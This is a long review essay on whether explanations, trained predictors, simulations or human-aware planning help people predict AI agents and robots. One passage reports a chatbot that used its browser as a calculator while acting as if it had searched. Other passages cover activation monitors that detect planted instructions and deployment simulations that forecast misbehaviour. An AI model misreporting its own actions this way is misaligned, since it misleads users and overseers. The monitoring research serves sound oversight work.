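Anderson and colleagues built a game in which an agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants and must attack one object at each decision. The agent gains points when enemies take damage and loses points when it or its friends do. After destroying its target, it moves to a new map with whatever health it has left. The agent is model-free, although its values forecast future score.

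The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None had taken an AI course or majored in computer science, and most had played strategy games. One group saw only the agent's actions. The other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants looked at the map and clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack. They saw the agent's choice and any explanation only after clicking, so an explanation could help only with later decisions.

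At the end, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four facts: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The paper's statistics imply a gap of about 23 points. Neither explanation alone produced a significant difference from the control group.

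No group's predictions became more accurate as the game went on, and the most accurate group changed from one decision to the next. Eleven of the 14 decisions fall into clear types.

| Decisions | Accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | At least 75% of the control group were right | The choice was easy; on 3 and 5 there was only one enemy |
| 6, 9, 11 | People with both explanations did worst and the control group did best | On 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health |
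| 4, 7 | Every group was at or below the 25% expected from guessing | The agent ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friend |
| 10, 12 | Every group was at or below 25% | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies |

The comments on decision 6 suggest how an explanation might make predictions worse. One person in the control group predicted correctly by reasoning that the agent would pick the enemy with the lowest health. Someone who saw both explanations predicted incorrectly after considering the agent's own health, then who was a friend, then a supposed preference for healthy enemies.

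However, if the four groups were equally good, each would come last on three or four of the 14 decisions by chance, so three last places are weak evidence that the combination made predictions worse. The evidence that it overloaded people is stronger. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that people with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. At every decision, the extra time they took also exceeded the sum of the extra times people took with each explanation alone.

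People who had seen reward bars often tried to predict the next set of bars and infer the action from them. They did this about three and a half times each on average, compared with once for people who had seen only saliency maps. This would work if they guessed the bars accurately, but there were 24 to guess, six for each of four possible targets. People who had only reward bars also referred to the map in front of them less often than any other group.

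Skill at describing the agent and skill at predicting it may also have different sources. In the control group, experience with strategy games correlated with better descriptions (r = 0.44) but barely with better predictions (r = 0.09).

The experiment cannot show that explanations had no effect on prediction, and it could have missed a modest average gain. All participants saw the same decisions in the same order, so harder maps late in the game could have hidden some learning. With about 31 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups on a single decision is roughly 25 percentage points. The researchers did not report a test of overall accuracy, arguing that opposite effects would cancel out if such different situations were pooled.

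### A flaw that only people with reward bars noticed

The best defense of explanations comes from the same experiment. During training, the agent sometimes picked a random action to explore, and some of those actions hit its friends. Because the update rule uses the agent's actual next action, a′, the penalties for these accidents became part of its forecasts. The random actions stopped after training, but the forecasts did not change, so the bars for harm to friends were often strongly negative even when the agent was about to attack an enemy.

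The flaw was hard to detect from the agent's play because the agent apparently never attacked a friend when it had another option. Eight participants described the flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, the chance that all eight would have seen them was about 0.3%. But most of the roughly 62 people who saw the bars missed the flaw.

One of those who understood it inferred that the agent expected to end up attacking its own friends if it lived long, so it chose the largest, healthiest enemy to take more damage and die sooner. Someone who knows this has reason to expect odd behavior on maps outside the experiment. That knowledge would not have helped with the 14 decisions, so a sceptic can't conclude from them that it has no value for prediction.

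Reward bars also seem to have helped when enemy tanks appeared. On decisions 3, 4 and 7, the two groups with bars predicted best. None of the agent's six reward types covered damage to tanks, and people could learn this from the bars. It may be why the agent ignored tanks when it could attack something else. The benefit was small, however. Only 19 people got decision 4 right, 13 of whom had seen reward bars. About one in five people with bars got it right, compared with one in ten of the rest, and that difference could easily be chance.

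### What researchers inferred from saliency maps

Anderson's participants were novices, but experts also draw unsupported conclusions from explanations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about game-playing agents. Of the 46 claims, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, and only 3 came with a further experiment to test it.

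The researchers then tested three such explanations themselves. They used versions of two Atari games in which they could move a wall or an enemy, instead of blurring or masking part of the picture as a perturbation method would. If an explanation was right, the saliency map should change correspondingly when the game changed.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps light up around such tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the bright patch faded as the tunnel moved left and grew stronger as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. If the explanation were right, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel. Its brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so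 it was poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. This might suggest that the agent uses the score to keep track of its route. The researchers froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes worsened the agent's results by different amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not which changes would do the most harm.

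The third explanation, that the agent watches for nearby enemies, was based on enemies seeming brighter when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, brightness had little or no relation to distance, and moving enemies closer or farther away had no significant effect on it.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They didn't ask anyone to predict the agents' moves, so we can only infer that the maps would make predictions worse. That inference is reasonable in the tunnel example, because a person who believed that the agent aims at tunnels would expect the same behavior wherever the tunnel was, without good evidence for expecting it.

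### Earlier results on classifiers

Research on classifiers, which do not plan, raised similar doubts. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found that only two clearly improved people's predictions. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a classifier's behavior around one input, improved predictions about income records by 11 percentage points (p = 0.014). Prototype explanations, which show the most similar of the system's stored examples, improved counterfactual predictions by 10 points (p = 0.032). The paper's main results include 20 such comparisons, so about one would be expected to reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped.

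Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind the classifier's answer. The ratings did not reliably indicate which explanations had helped. For film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 points. A combination of several methods earned some of the highest ratings but produced no significant gain in accuracy. Confidence can be similarly misleading, and users in the goal-identification study with Ms. Pacman were generally overconfident.

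Saliency maps did slightly better in a study of image recognition. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people whether a classifier would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, participants could study 12 similar examples and the classifier's results on them. Those who also saw saliency maps for the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045).

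The maps had a much larger effect on what people said. When asked to list what the classifier responded to, participants with maps named mostly features a map could highlight, such as ears or legs (84%, compared with 55% among people without maps). Confidence did not differ between the groups. Across the whole study, people were right about 79% of the pictures the classifier got right but less than half of those it got wrong, which are the cases a supervisor most needs to foresee.

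*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could use what they had learned about a classifier to influence it. Participants edited hotel reviews to lower the classifier's confidence in its original judgment that a review was genuine or fake. For a classifier built on the language model BERT, seeing the important words highlighted in individual reviews did not help participants do this, but seeing the overall word weights of a simpler model that imitated the classifier did.

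Some explanations did improve predictions in these studies, which is evidence against the extreme version of the sceptical view. The studies support a milder version, in which the gains are small, depend on the task and have little to do with how much people like the explanation.

### The format people prefer and the format that works

Another approach is to give the agent a policy that people can read in full. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tried this with a simulated self-driving car on a highway. The car followed a decision tree with at most seven yes-or-no questions, arranged in three levels. The 231 participants saw the policy as a tree, a short computer program, plain text, or simplified text with a clearer layout.

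All participants watched four clips and picked the car's next actions from five options, then did so again with the explanation. People who had the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the simplified text (p < 0.001), and 1.1 more than people with the plain text (p < 0.01). Yet participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree.

All four formats expressed the same policy, so the large differences in accuracy came from how easily people could apply it to a case. The result does not fully support either side. It confirms that one format can seem more useful than another while actually being less useful, but it also shows that the right presentation can matter a great deal. Because everyone received some explanation, the study does not show how much the tree helped compared with no explanation.

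The result also depends on the policy being small enough to fit on a page, which let participants find the answer by following the branches rather than generalizing from examples. The decision process of a game-playing agent that searches through thousands of positions cannot be laid out on a page in this way.

### Predicting a surrogate instead of the agent

When a policy is too large to read, researchers often show people a simpler surrogate. Someone who reads the surrogate correctly can predict what it will do, but whether they can also predict the agent depends on how closely the surrogate matches it.

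In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted decision trees to neural networks that play Ms. Pac-Man and other games. They let each agent play 1,000 games, recorded its choice in every state it visited, reduced each screen to 16 numbers and trained a tree to reproduce the choices. Fifty people then received a tree and the numbers for four game states, and worked out which action the tree would take. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action, even if the original agent would have acted differently.

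A typical step in the tree checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The features have no names or known meaning in the game, so someone could answer every question without knowing anything about Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers also cut the printed tree to three levels to make it legible, which made it shorter than the surrogate they tested as a player. The experiment therefore measured whether people can follow a small tree, and it provides little evidence about whether they can predict the agent's moves.

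A surrogate can often choose a different action from the agent it imitates. In another game, LunarLander, a tree agreed with one of the agents in 78% of states. A person who predicted that tree perfectly would be right about the agent's next action 78% of the time. If the disagreements were independent, that person would be right about five actions in a row only 29% of the time. Someone who read the tree correctly only 90% of the time could predict the agent's next action with 68% to 88% accuracy, depending on how often their mistakes happened to match the agent's choices.

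The agreement rate also counts every state equally, although some matter much more than others. When the LunarLander tree played the game itself, it earned only 46% of the agent's score. Another surrogate, based on logistic regression, agreed with the agent less often, in 73% of states, but earned almost twice the agent's score. Neither surrogate's score could have been predicted from its agreement rate.

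Checking people's predictions against the original agent's behavior avoids this confusion. The rescue-team study did this, although its explanations came from a surrogate tree. The self-driving study didn't have this problem because its tree was the car's actual policy.

A decision tree can match a planning agent's actions in every recorded state and still mislead people about what the agent will do in other states. If the third square is wet in every recording of the wet-floor robot, a tree with the rule "on the second square, go left" can match the robot's first move every time. But if the robot plans, a person who has learned that tree perfectly will predict the wrong move once the floor dries.

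## The view that prediction should be left to trained predictors and simulation

A program trained on thousands of a robot's past moves might predict whether the robot will enter a wet square, or a simulation might show what it does next, so a person doesn't have to work out the answer. With an explanation, somebody first has to turn the robot's computations into words or pictures, and a reader then has to turn those into a prediction. Information can get lost at either step.

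Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) argue for this view explicitly in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*. They propose skipping explanations and training a model to make the forecasts that people would otherwise try to draw from them. The most detailed evidence on planning agents comes from Chung and colleagues, who studied what information about an agent best helps a trained network predict it, but make no claim against explanations.

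*Human control redressed* gives some reason to doubt unaided human forecasts. Participants guessed whether spaceship landings in a lunar lander game would succeed. They predicted landings by AI less accurately than landings by humans, did not notice the difference, and overestimated their own skill. These results don't show whether a machine would predict better.

### How the Sokoban experiment worked

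Chung and colleagues trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, and DRC plans implicitly. IMPALA has no world model or search procedure and shows no planning-like behavior.

For each agent, the researchers trained a predictor network on 50,000 recorded steps and tested it on new levels. The network had to predict all five of the agent's next actions correctly, and whether the agent would step on a marked tile within five steps. The baseline network received only the current state and action. The researchers then added information in one of two ways.

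The *inner-state* method adds part of the computation that produced the current action. For MuZero, this was the rollout its search had visited most often, and for Thinker, it was all the rollouts. DRC and IMPALA have no rollouts, so the researchers used the activity of the agents' networks.

The *simulation* method needs a separate world model, which the researchers trained to imitate the game. From the current state, the agent chose an action, the world model produced the next state, and the process repeated. The predictor received the resulting rollouts. The researchers used this method only on DRC and IMPALA. Simulating MuZero would require a complete search at every imagined step.

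Chung and colleagues compare the inner-state method to reading an animal's brain activity, and simulation to putting the animal in an artificial world and watching it. They expected inner states to be more useful unless the world model was very accurate.

### What the predictors got right

MuZero's plans raised the share of fully correct five-action forecasts from 40% to 87%, closing more than three-quarters of the gap to perfect prediction. If errors at each step were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%.

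Inner states improved action forecasts less for DRC and IMPALA than for the explicit planners. They also did not help predict whether DRC or IMPALA would step on the marked tile, while the explicit planners' plans did help. The researchers suggest that DRC and IMPALA ignored the tile because it was irrelevant to solving the puzzle. A rollout lists moves, so a predictor can trace the route and check whether it crosses any tile, but network activity has to be decoded first. The smaller gains for DRC therefore don't show that it lacked a plan, and Bush and colleagues later found evidence of one.

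Simulation did best when the world model was accurate. It predicted DRC and IMPALA even better than the inner-state method predicted the explicit planners.

The researchers then made the world model worse by using a smaller network for it, making the game partly random, or hiding part of the state. Simulation generally lost more accuracy in predicting actions than the inner-state method did, while the results for the marked tile were mixed. The plans came from MuZero and Thinker and the simulations from DRC and IMPALA, so some of the difference may be due to the agents rather than the methods.

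### Why a plan can be informative when the world model is poor

Suppose the wet-floor robot plans with a faulty world model that treats the third square as wet after it has dried. Its plan will start with a needless detour, and the robot will take that detour. The plan still predicts the robot's behavior correctly, because the robot acts on the same mistake about the floor.

Errors in a simulation can compound. If the world model puts a box one square too far left, the agent responds to the wrong position, and its response leads to another wrong position. DRC and IMPALA learned to play in the real game, so they weren't trained to handle a world model's errors, unlike MuZero and Thinker, which learned to act with their own imperfect models.

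MuZero's model is trained only to predict rewards, future score and the agent's own choices, not to reproduce the whole game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, explains that the model's transitions need not match real states. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested such models in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. The models estimated a policy's value less accurately the further that policy was from the one that had generated the training data.

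MuZero's search partly avoids this weakness. At each point in a rollout, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √(Σ_b N(z, b)) / (1 + N(z, a)).

Here z is the imagined state, Q is the estimated value of action a, and N is the number of times the search has tried an action. The factor c changes slowly with the number of visits. The policy prior π is the probability that a trained network assigns to the action before any search. If two actions have been visited equally often, one with a prior of 50% gets fifty times the bonus of one with a prior of 1%. The search therefore mostly explores the agent's usual moves, where its model is more accurate.

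This may also help explain why MuZero's plans predict its actions so well. A rollout that stays close to the agent's usual behavior will often match its next few moves, even if the search added little foresight.

### Forecasting language models from their reasoning

Levy and colleagues applied the trained-predictor approach to reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their forecaster reads one prompt and the model's reasoning and answer, then estimates either how likely the model is to repeat the answer on another run or how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer.

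The training data required no human labels. The researchers ran the reasoning model ten times on each prompt. If eight runs gave the same answer, each of those eight matched seven of the other nine runs, a repeat rate of 7 out of 9. For the other task, they removed one part of the prompt at a time and ran the model ten more times. The forecaster began as a copy of the reasoning model, and training adjusted the whole copy.

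The table shows results for Qwen3.5-2B, one of the two models they studied. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the forecasts put all cases in the right order and 0 means the forecast order had no relation to the right one.

| Forecaster | Effect of removing part of the prompt | Chance of repeating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the same text | 0.52 | 0.27 |
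| GPT-5.4, reading the same text | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The trained forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the readers' estimated computing power. But the readers had no training on the target model's behavior. Some of the forecaster's advantage may come from training on many examples, which could help a human reader too.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text contains information that an ordinary reading misses. Their tests on the other model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, support this for predicting repeated answers, where leaving out the reasoning cut the forecaster's score from 0.57 to 0.32. For predicting the effect of removing part of the prompt, the score fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the reasoning added very little to the prompt and the answer.

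Forecasters also transferred poorly to unfamiliar material. One trained on two datasets scored 0.005, no better than guessing, on repeated answers in a third, a set of logic puzzles. After up to 600 more training steps on the puzzles, it scored 0.44.

A trained predictor can sometimes work with very little data about the agent it predicts. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026), researchers trained a predictor on 13 agents and tested it on 91 others that negotiate and trade in natural language. For each new agent, the predictor received only a few complete past games and no information about the agent's internals. It outperformed a language model asked directly for a prediction.

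### How much inner states add for language models

The large gain from MuZero's plans may not carry over to language models. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to detect whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the internal activity that had produced the answer, while others used the same model's activity as it processed a paraphrase, a reformatted copy or a replay of the conversation.

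Each monitor's score was the chance that it would rank a random case of changed behavior above a random case of unchanged behavior. Monitors with the original activity scored 0.96 to 0.98 across four models, but the best alternative scored at most 0.014 lower. The original activity helped more when a paraphrase would have changed the model's behavior.

This shows that running the model again on similar text can recover most of the useful information. The alternative monitors still needed access to the model, since they ran on it too. The tests allowed only two answers and no written reasoning, so the results may not apply to an agent in the middle of a long task.

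### Simulating robots and chatbots

World models have improved greatly since the Sokoban experiment. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, adapts a video-generating model to predict what a robot's four cameras will show after a series of movements. The robot's policy uses the generated video to choose its next movements, and the model then generates more video in response.

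The team compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulation accurately ranked eight policies by how often they succeeded. It also exposed dangerous behavior. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both happened again when the team rebuilt the scenes with real props.

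However, the simulated success rates were too low, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, and each episode lasted only eight seconds. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real evaluations, but a high correlation does not guarantee correct rates. For example, if three policies really succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time and the simulation gives 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation is perfect. A correct ranking also does not show what a particular robot will do next. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may be inaccurate for one that reaches new states or exploits the simulator's errors.

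For a chatbot, much of the environment is the conversation, which makes simulation easier. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then estimate how often the new model misbehaves.

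The researchers compared these estimates with what happened after release. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of misbehavior would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests based on deliberately difficult prompts predicted 7 correctly. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that no rate would change.

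The largest error was in forecasting how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

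Rare failures are harder to find by simulation. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including one.

### False alarms

Rare events also cause trouble for predictors that warn about a single agent. A predictor might catch 90% of dangerous events and give a false alarm in 5% of safe states. If the event follows 1% of states, then across 10,000 states the predictor would catch 90 of the 100 events and give 495 false alarms, so about 15% of its warnings would be correct.

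| | Event follows | No event follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. The predictor is correct in 95% of states, but one that never gave an alarm would be correct in 99%. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% with no loss of detections.

Using a simulation to check each of the predictor's alarms can reduce false alarms. If the simulation had the same error rates as the predictor and its mistakes were independent, about 77% of the confirmed alarms would be right, but 19 events would be missed instead of 10. In practice, the two methods would probably share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

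Whether a 15% hit rate is acceptable depends on how disruptive the response to an alarm is. Slowing a robot for a second may be worth it even if most alarms are false, while stopping a car on a motorway may not be. Even an accurate warning is of little use if no available action would prevent the failure. *RESCUE* (2026) tests the effect of intervening on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It restores the robot to a saved state, tries different interventions and compares the cost of finishing the task after each one.

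### Objections to leaving people out

No human took part in the Sokoban experiment, so it cannot show that a trained predictor beats a person with an explanation. A fair comparison would give people and the network the same rollouts and score both on the same five actions. Levy and colleagues' study also had no human readers. Supporters can reply that an automatic brake doesn't need a human reader, but that reply holds only where somebody has decided in advance what should trigger the brake.

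Access is another difficulty. The inner-state method requires the agent's internal computations, which a company may not share with outsiders. Simulation requires at least a copy of the agent that researchers can run. Without either, a predictor can learn only from past behavior. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that past behavior can leave an agent's choice in a new situation undetermined.

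Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. For the 40% of patients with healthy blood pressure, B always works and A works half the time. For everyone else, each treatment works a third of the time. The AI has learned all this correctly. Now every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Two world models fit the earlier data equally well, but one implies that B will work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, while the other implies 40% for B and 80% for A. An observer who has seen only the AI's past behavior can't know which treatment it will choose.

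The result applies to human observers as much as to trained predictors, and it assumes that the agent picks the option its world model rates best. Running the agent in a simulation of the new situation avoids the problem because it shows what the agent chooses, but only if the simulation is realistic enough.

A predictor trained to warn about one tile also cannot warn about another. Someone has to choose the event in advance, and the most harmful event may be one that nobody thought of. Simulation is more flexible because people can search the recorded behavior for surprises. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to use it.

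Finally, a forecast alone does not explain the predicted behavior. An engineer who knows there is an 80% chance that the robot will drop the cup still does not know whether to change the gripper, the lighting or the training data. Some recent predictors provide more information. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a small model that uses a robot's internal states to predict failures and classify them by type from a fixed list, which can help in choosing a response.

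*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) goes further by breaking the inner signals that predict success or failure into separate features. An AI model then describes what the robot was doing when each feature became active. Such a description might explain why an alarm went off, but like any explanation, it would have to be tested with people to show whether it helps them predict the robot's next failure.

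## The view that the planner should be built to match what people expect

The wet-floor robot's first move surprises only people who mistakenly think the floor is dry. They expect the robot to go straight, and their reasoning is as sound as the robot's, since on a dry floor the straight route would be worth 16 points and the detour 12.

Researchers in human-aware planning design planners around the people who watch or work with them. They attribute much of the surprise that AI systems cause to mismatches between how the systems plan and what people expect. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) distinguish the model that a robot plans with from the model that a person has of the robot, which includes the person's beliefs about its surroundings, abilities, costs and goals. When the two models favor different plans, the robot can either correct the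 person's model with an explanation or follow the plan that the person expects.

### Explicable, legible and predictable behavior

Behavior is *explicable* if it is what the observer would expect. Sreedharan and colleagues score a plan π by its distance from the nearest plan that the person expects. In its simplest form, the score is

E(π) = −min D(π, π′),

where the minimum is over the expected plans π′ and D measures how much two plans differ. One choice for D is the extra cost of the plan according to the person's own model. To someone who thinks the floor is dry, the detour wastes 4 points, so it scores −4, while the straight route scores 0.

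Behavior is *legible* if it quickly reveals a goal that the observer does not know. If the robot had two possible docks, first moves that made sense for only one of them would be legible.

Behavior is *predictable* if an observer who knows the goal can guess what comes next. Sreedharan and colleagues measure this as 1 divided by the number of ways the observer thinks the robot might finish, given its moves so far. Suppose a robot has to cross a dry floor of three squares by three, from the bottom left corner to the top right. All six of the shortest routes are explicable, but nobody can tell in advance which one the robot will take. If it starts by going right twice, only one shortest route remains, whereas two remain if it goes right and then up. A planner designed to be predictable would go right twice, which makes the route no longer.

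Researchers who study robot motion use the words a little differently. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) call a motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. This is close to what Sreedharan and colleagues call explicable. The difference between predictable and explicable motion is usually small for a robot arm, because people expect the arm to take the most direct path and there is often only one.

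### A path that is legible but not predictable

Suppose two cups stand 20 centimeters apart, and a robot hand starts 50 centimeters in front of the point midway between them. The hand will pick up the cup on the right. A straight reach is 51 centimeters long. A bent reach, which swings out to a point 15 centimeters right of the center line and comes back to the cup, is about 55 centimeters long.

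Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient motion and find a path exponentially less likely the more it costs. If the observer considers only the shortest way to finish, and thought both cups equally likely at the start, the probability of a goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−k × detour to G).

The detour is the distance already covered, plus the straight distance from the hand to G, minus the straight distance from the starting point to G. The constant k sets how strongly the observer expects efficiency. With k at 0.2 per centimeter, a value chosen for illustration, the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 68% halfway through the straight reach and 88% halfway through the bent one. The bent path is therefore more legible, but it is also less predictable, because someone who already knew which cup the robot was reaching for would consider the straight path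 about twice as likely.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a legibility score for a whole movement. It averages the observer's probability for the true goal g* over time, with a weight f(t) that counts early moments more:

Legibility = ∫ P(g* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

A planner that maximized this score alone would exaggerate too much. If the hand swung 40 centimeters to the right, the formula would give the right-hand cup a probability of 97%, because it includes only two goals. A real observer might think the hand was reaching for something else or had broken down. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a path may depart from the expected one. In their studies with novices, legibility rose significantly within the limit, but beyond it people became significantly less confident that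 they knew what the robot intended.

Experiments in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict for real observers. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that designing a robot's motion to be predictable or legible improved performance when people worked with it on a physical task.

The motion studies are the view's most direct evidence about prediction, since a movement is defined as legible if people can infer the goal from it before the robot reaches it. But the studies mostly concern short movements toward visible objects, and people who know the goal can't necessarily predict every movement. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot with an obvious goal can still surprise people by jittering or abruptly changing its plan.

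### Correcting the person's model

A robot that keeps to its own plan can tell people what they are missing. *Model reconciliation* is the search for corrections to the person's model after which the robot's plan is also the best plan there. In symbols, if M is the person's model, a set of corrections ε explains the plan π when

cost of π in M + ε = lowest cost of any plan in M + ε.

Suppose a robot is on its way to a casualty in a damaged building, while its commander follows from outside with an old map.

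| Route | Time | Commander's map | Actual building |
|---|---|---|---|
| East corridor | 5 minutes | Open | Blocked by rubble |
| Stairs | 7 minutes | Behind a locked door | Door open, stairs collapsed |
| Loading bay | 12 minutes | Open | Open |

The basement ceiling has also collapsed, but no route to this casualty goes through the basement. The robot heads for the loading bay. The commander expected it to use the east corridor and asks why.

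The commander's map is wrong about the rubble, the door, the stairs and the ceiling. To find the shortest explanation, a program can try each correction alone, then every pair, and so on. It plans again on each corrected map and stops when the loading bay is the best route. Here, correcting the rubble is enough, because the map still shows the stairs behind a locked door and the loading bay is the only route left. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation like "Rubble blocks the east corridor" a *minimally complete explanation*. Finding one can take much longer when the models differ in many ways, since 20 differences can form more than a million combinations.

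Mentioning only the errors along the robot's route would not help, because the map is right about the loading bay. Listing all four errors would work, but two of them don't affect the choice once the commander knows about the rubble and the stairs.

A minimal explanation can stop working as the person learns more. If the commander later hears that the door is open, they will think the robot could have taken the stairs in 7 minutes. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest one that remains valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. Here it consists of two facts, that rubble blocks the corridor and that the stairs have collapsed.

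Adding facts to a minimal explanation doesn't always produce a lasting one. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The tucking looks unnecessary to someone who knows none of this, and the minimal explanation is that Fetch can move only with its arm tucked in. If that person then learns that Fetch must also lower its torso, the plan will seem to be missing a step. The lasting explanation is instead that tucking in the arm lowers the torso and that Fetch can move only with its torso lowered.

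Both kinds of explanation guarantee agreement about only one plan. Suppose the commander's map shows that the quickest route to the next casualty goes through the basement. Neither explanation mentioned the fallen ceiling, so the commander will predict the wrong route. Leaving out facts that are irrelevant to the current plan makes an explanation easier to read, but those facts may be essential for predicting the next plan.

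### Comparing the plan with the user's alternative

Someone who asks why a planner did something often has an alternative in mind. A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "Why this rather than that?" One way to produce one is to force the planner to follow the user's suggestion and compare the result with the original plan.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) develops this method for systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a car's speed. Users can ask why the plan doesn't replace one action with another, leave an action out, or perform it before or after a certain time. A program turns the question into a rule, adds it to the planning problem and plans again. If the planner finds no plan that follows the rule, one may not exist, or the planner may have missed it. Sarwar therefore adds a check that can prove, within set bounds, that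 no such plan exists.

A person might ask the wet-floor robot, "Why not go right first?" If the robot has to go right first, its best plan is the straight route, which saves 4 points in moves but loses an expected 6 points to falls. The person can work out from that comparison that the robot would go right if the penalty for a fall were less than 16 points.

In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues apply the idea to robots that move through cluttered rooms. If the user's suggested path would cause a collision, their program finds the nearest path that works and compares its cost with the original's. In one demonstration, the planner had missed the suggested way around a table because it had only 10 seconds to search. With about 30 seconds, it found a path close to the suggestion. In cases like this, the surprise comes from the planner's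 limits, and correcting the user's model of the room would not remove it. The 29 roboticists who read the explanations gave them a median satisfaction rating of 6 out of 7, but the study did not test whether they could predict the planner's next path.

### What the user studies measured

The main user studies of explained plans did not ask people to predict behavior either. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues ran two experiments with a simulated rescue robot. In the first, 22 people took the robot's place and explained 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Most of those free to write at any length passed on every difference between the maps, while most of those asked to be brief gave only the minimal set of differences. The researchers told everyone to mark corrections on the map, so the experiment can't show that people would explain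 routes this way unprompted.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw the robot's route on their own map and judged whether it was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for explanations mostly judged correctly.

However, whenever the robot gave a complete explanation, the correct answer was "best possible", so people who just trusted the robot would have done equally well. People also mostly judged correctly when the explanation showed only that the route was passable, which suggests that they paid attention to the content. The experiment had no control group without access to explanations, and the participants had already seen the route they were judging.

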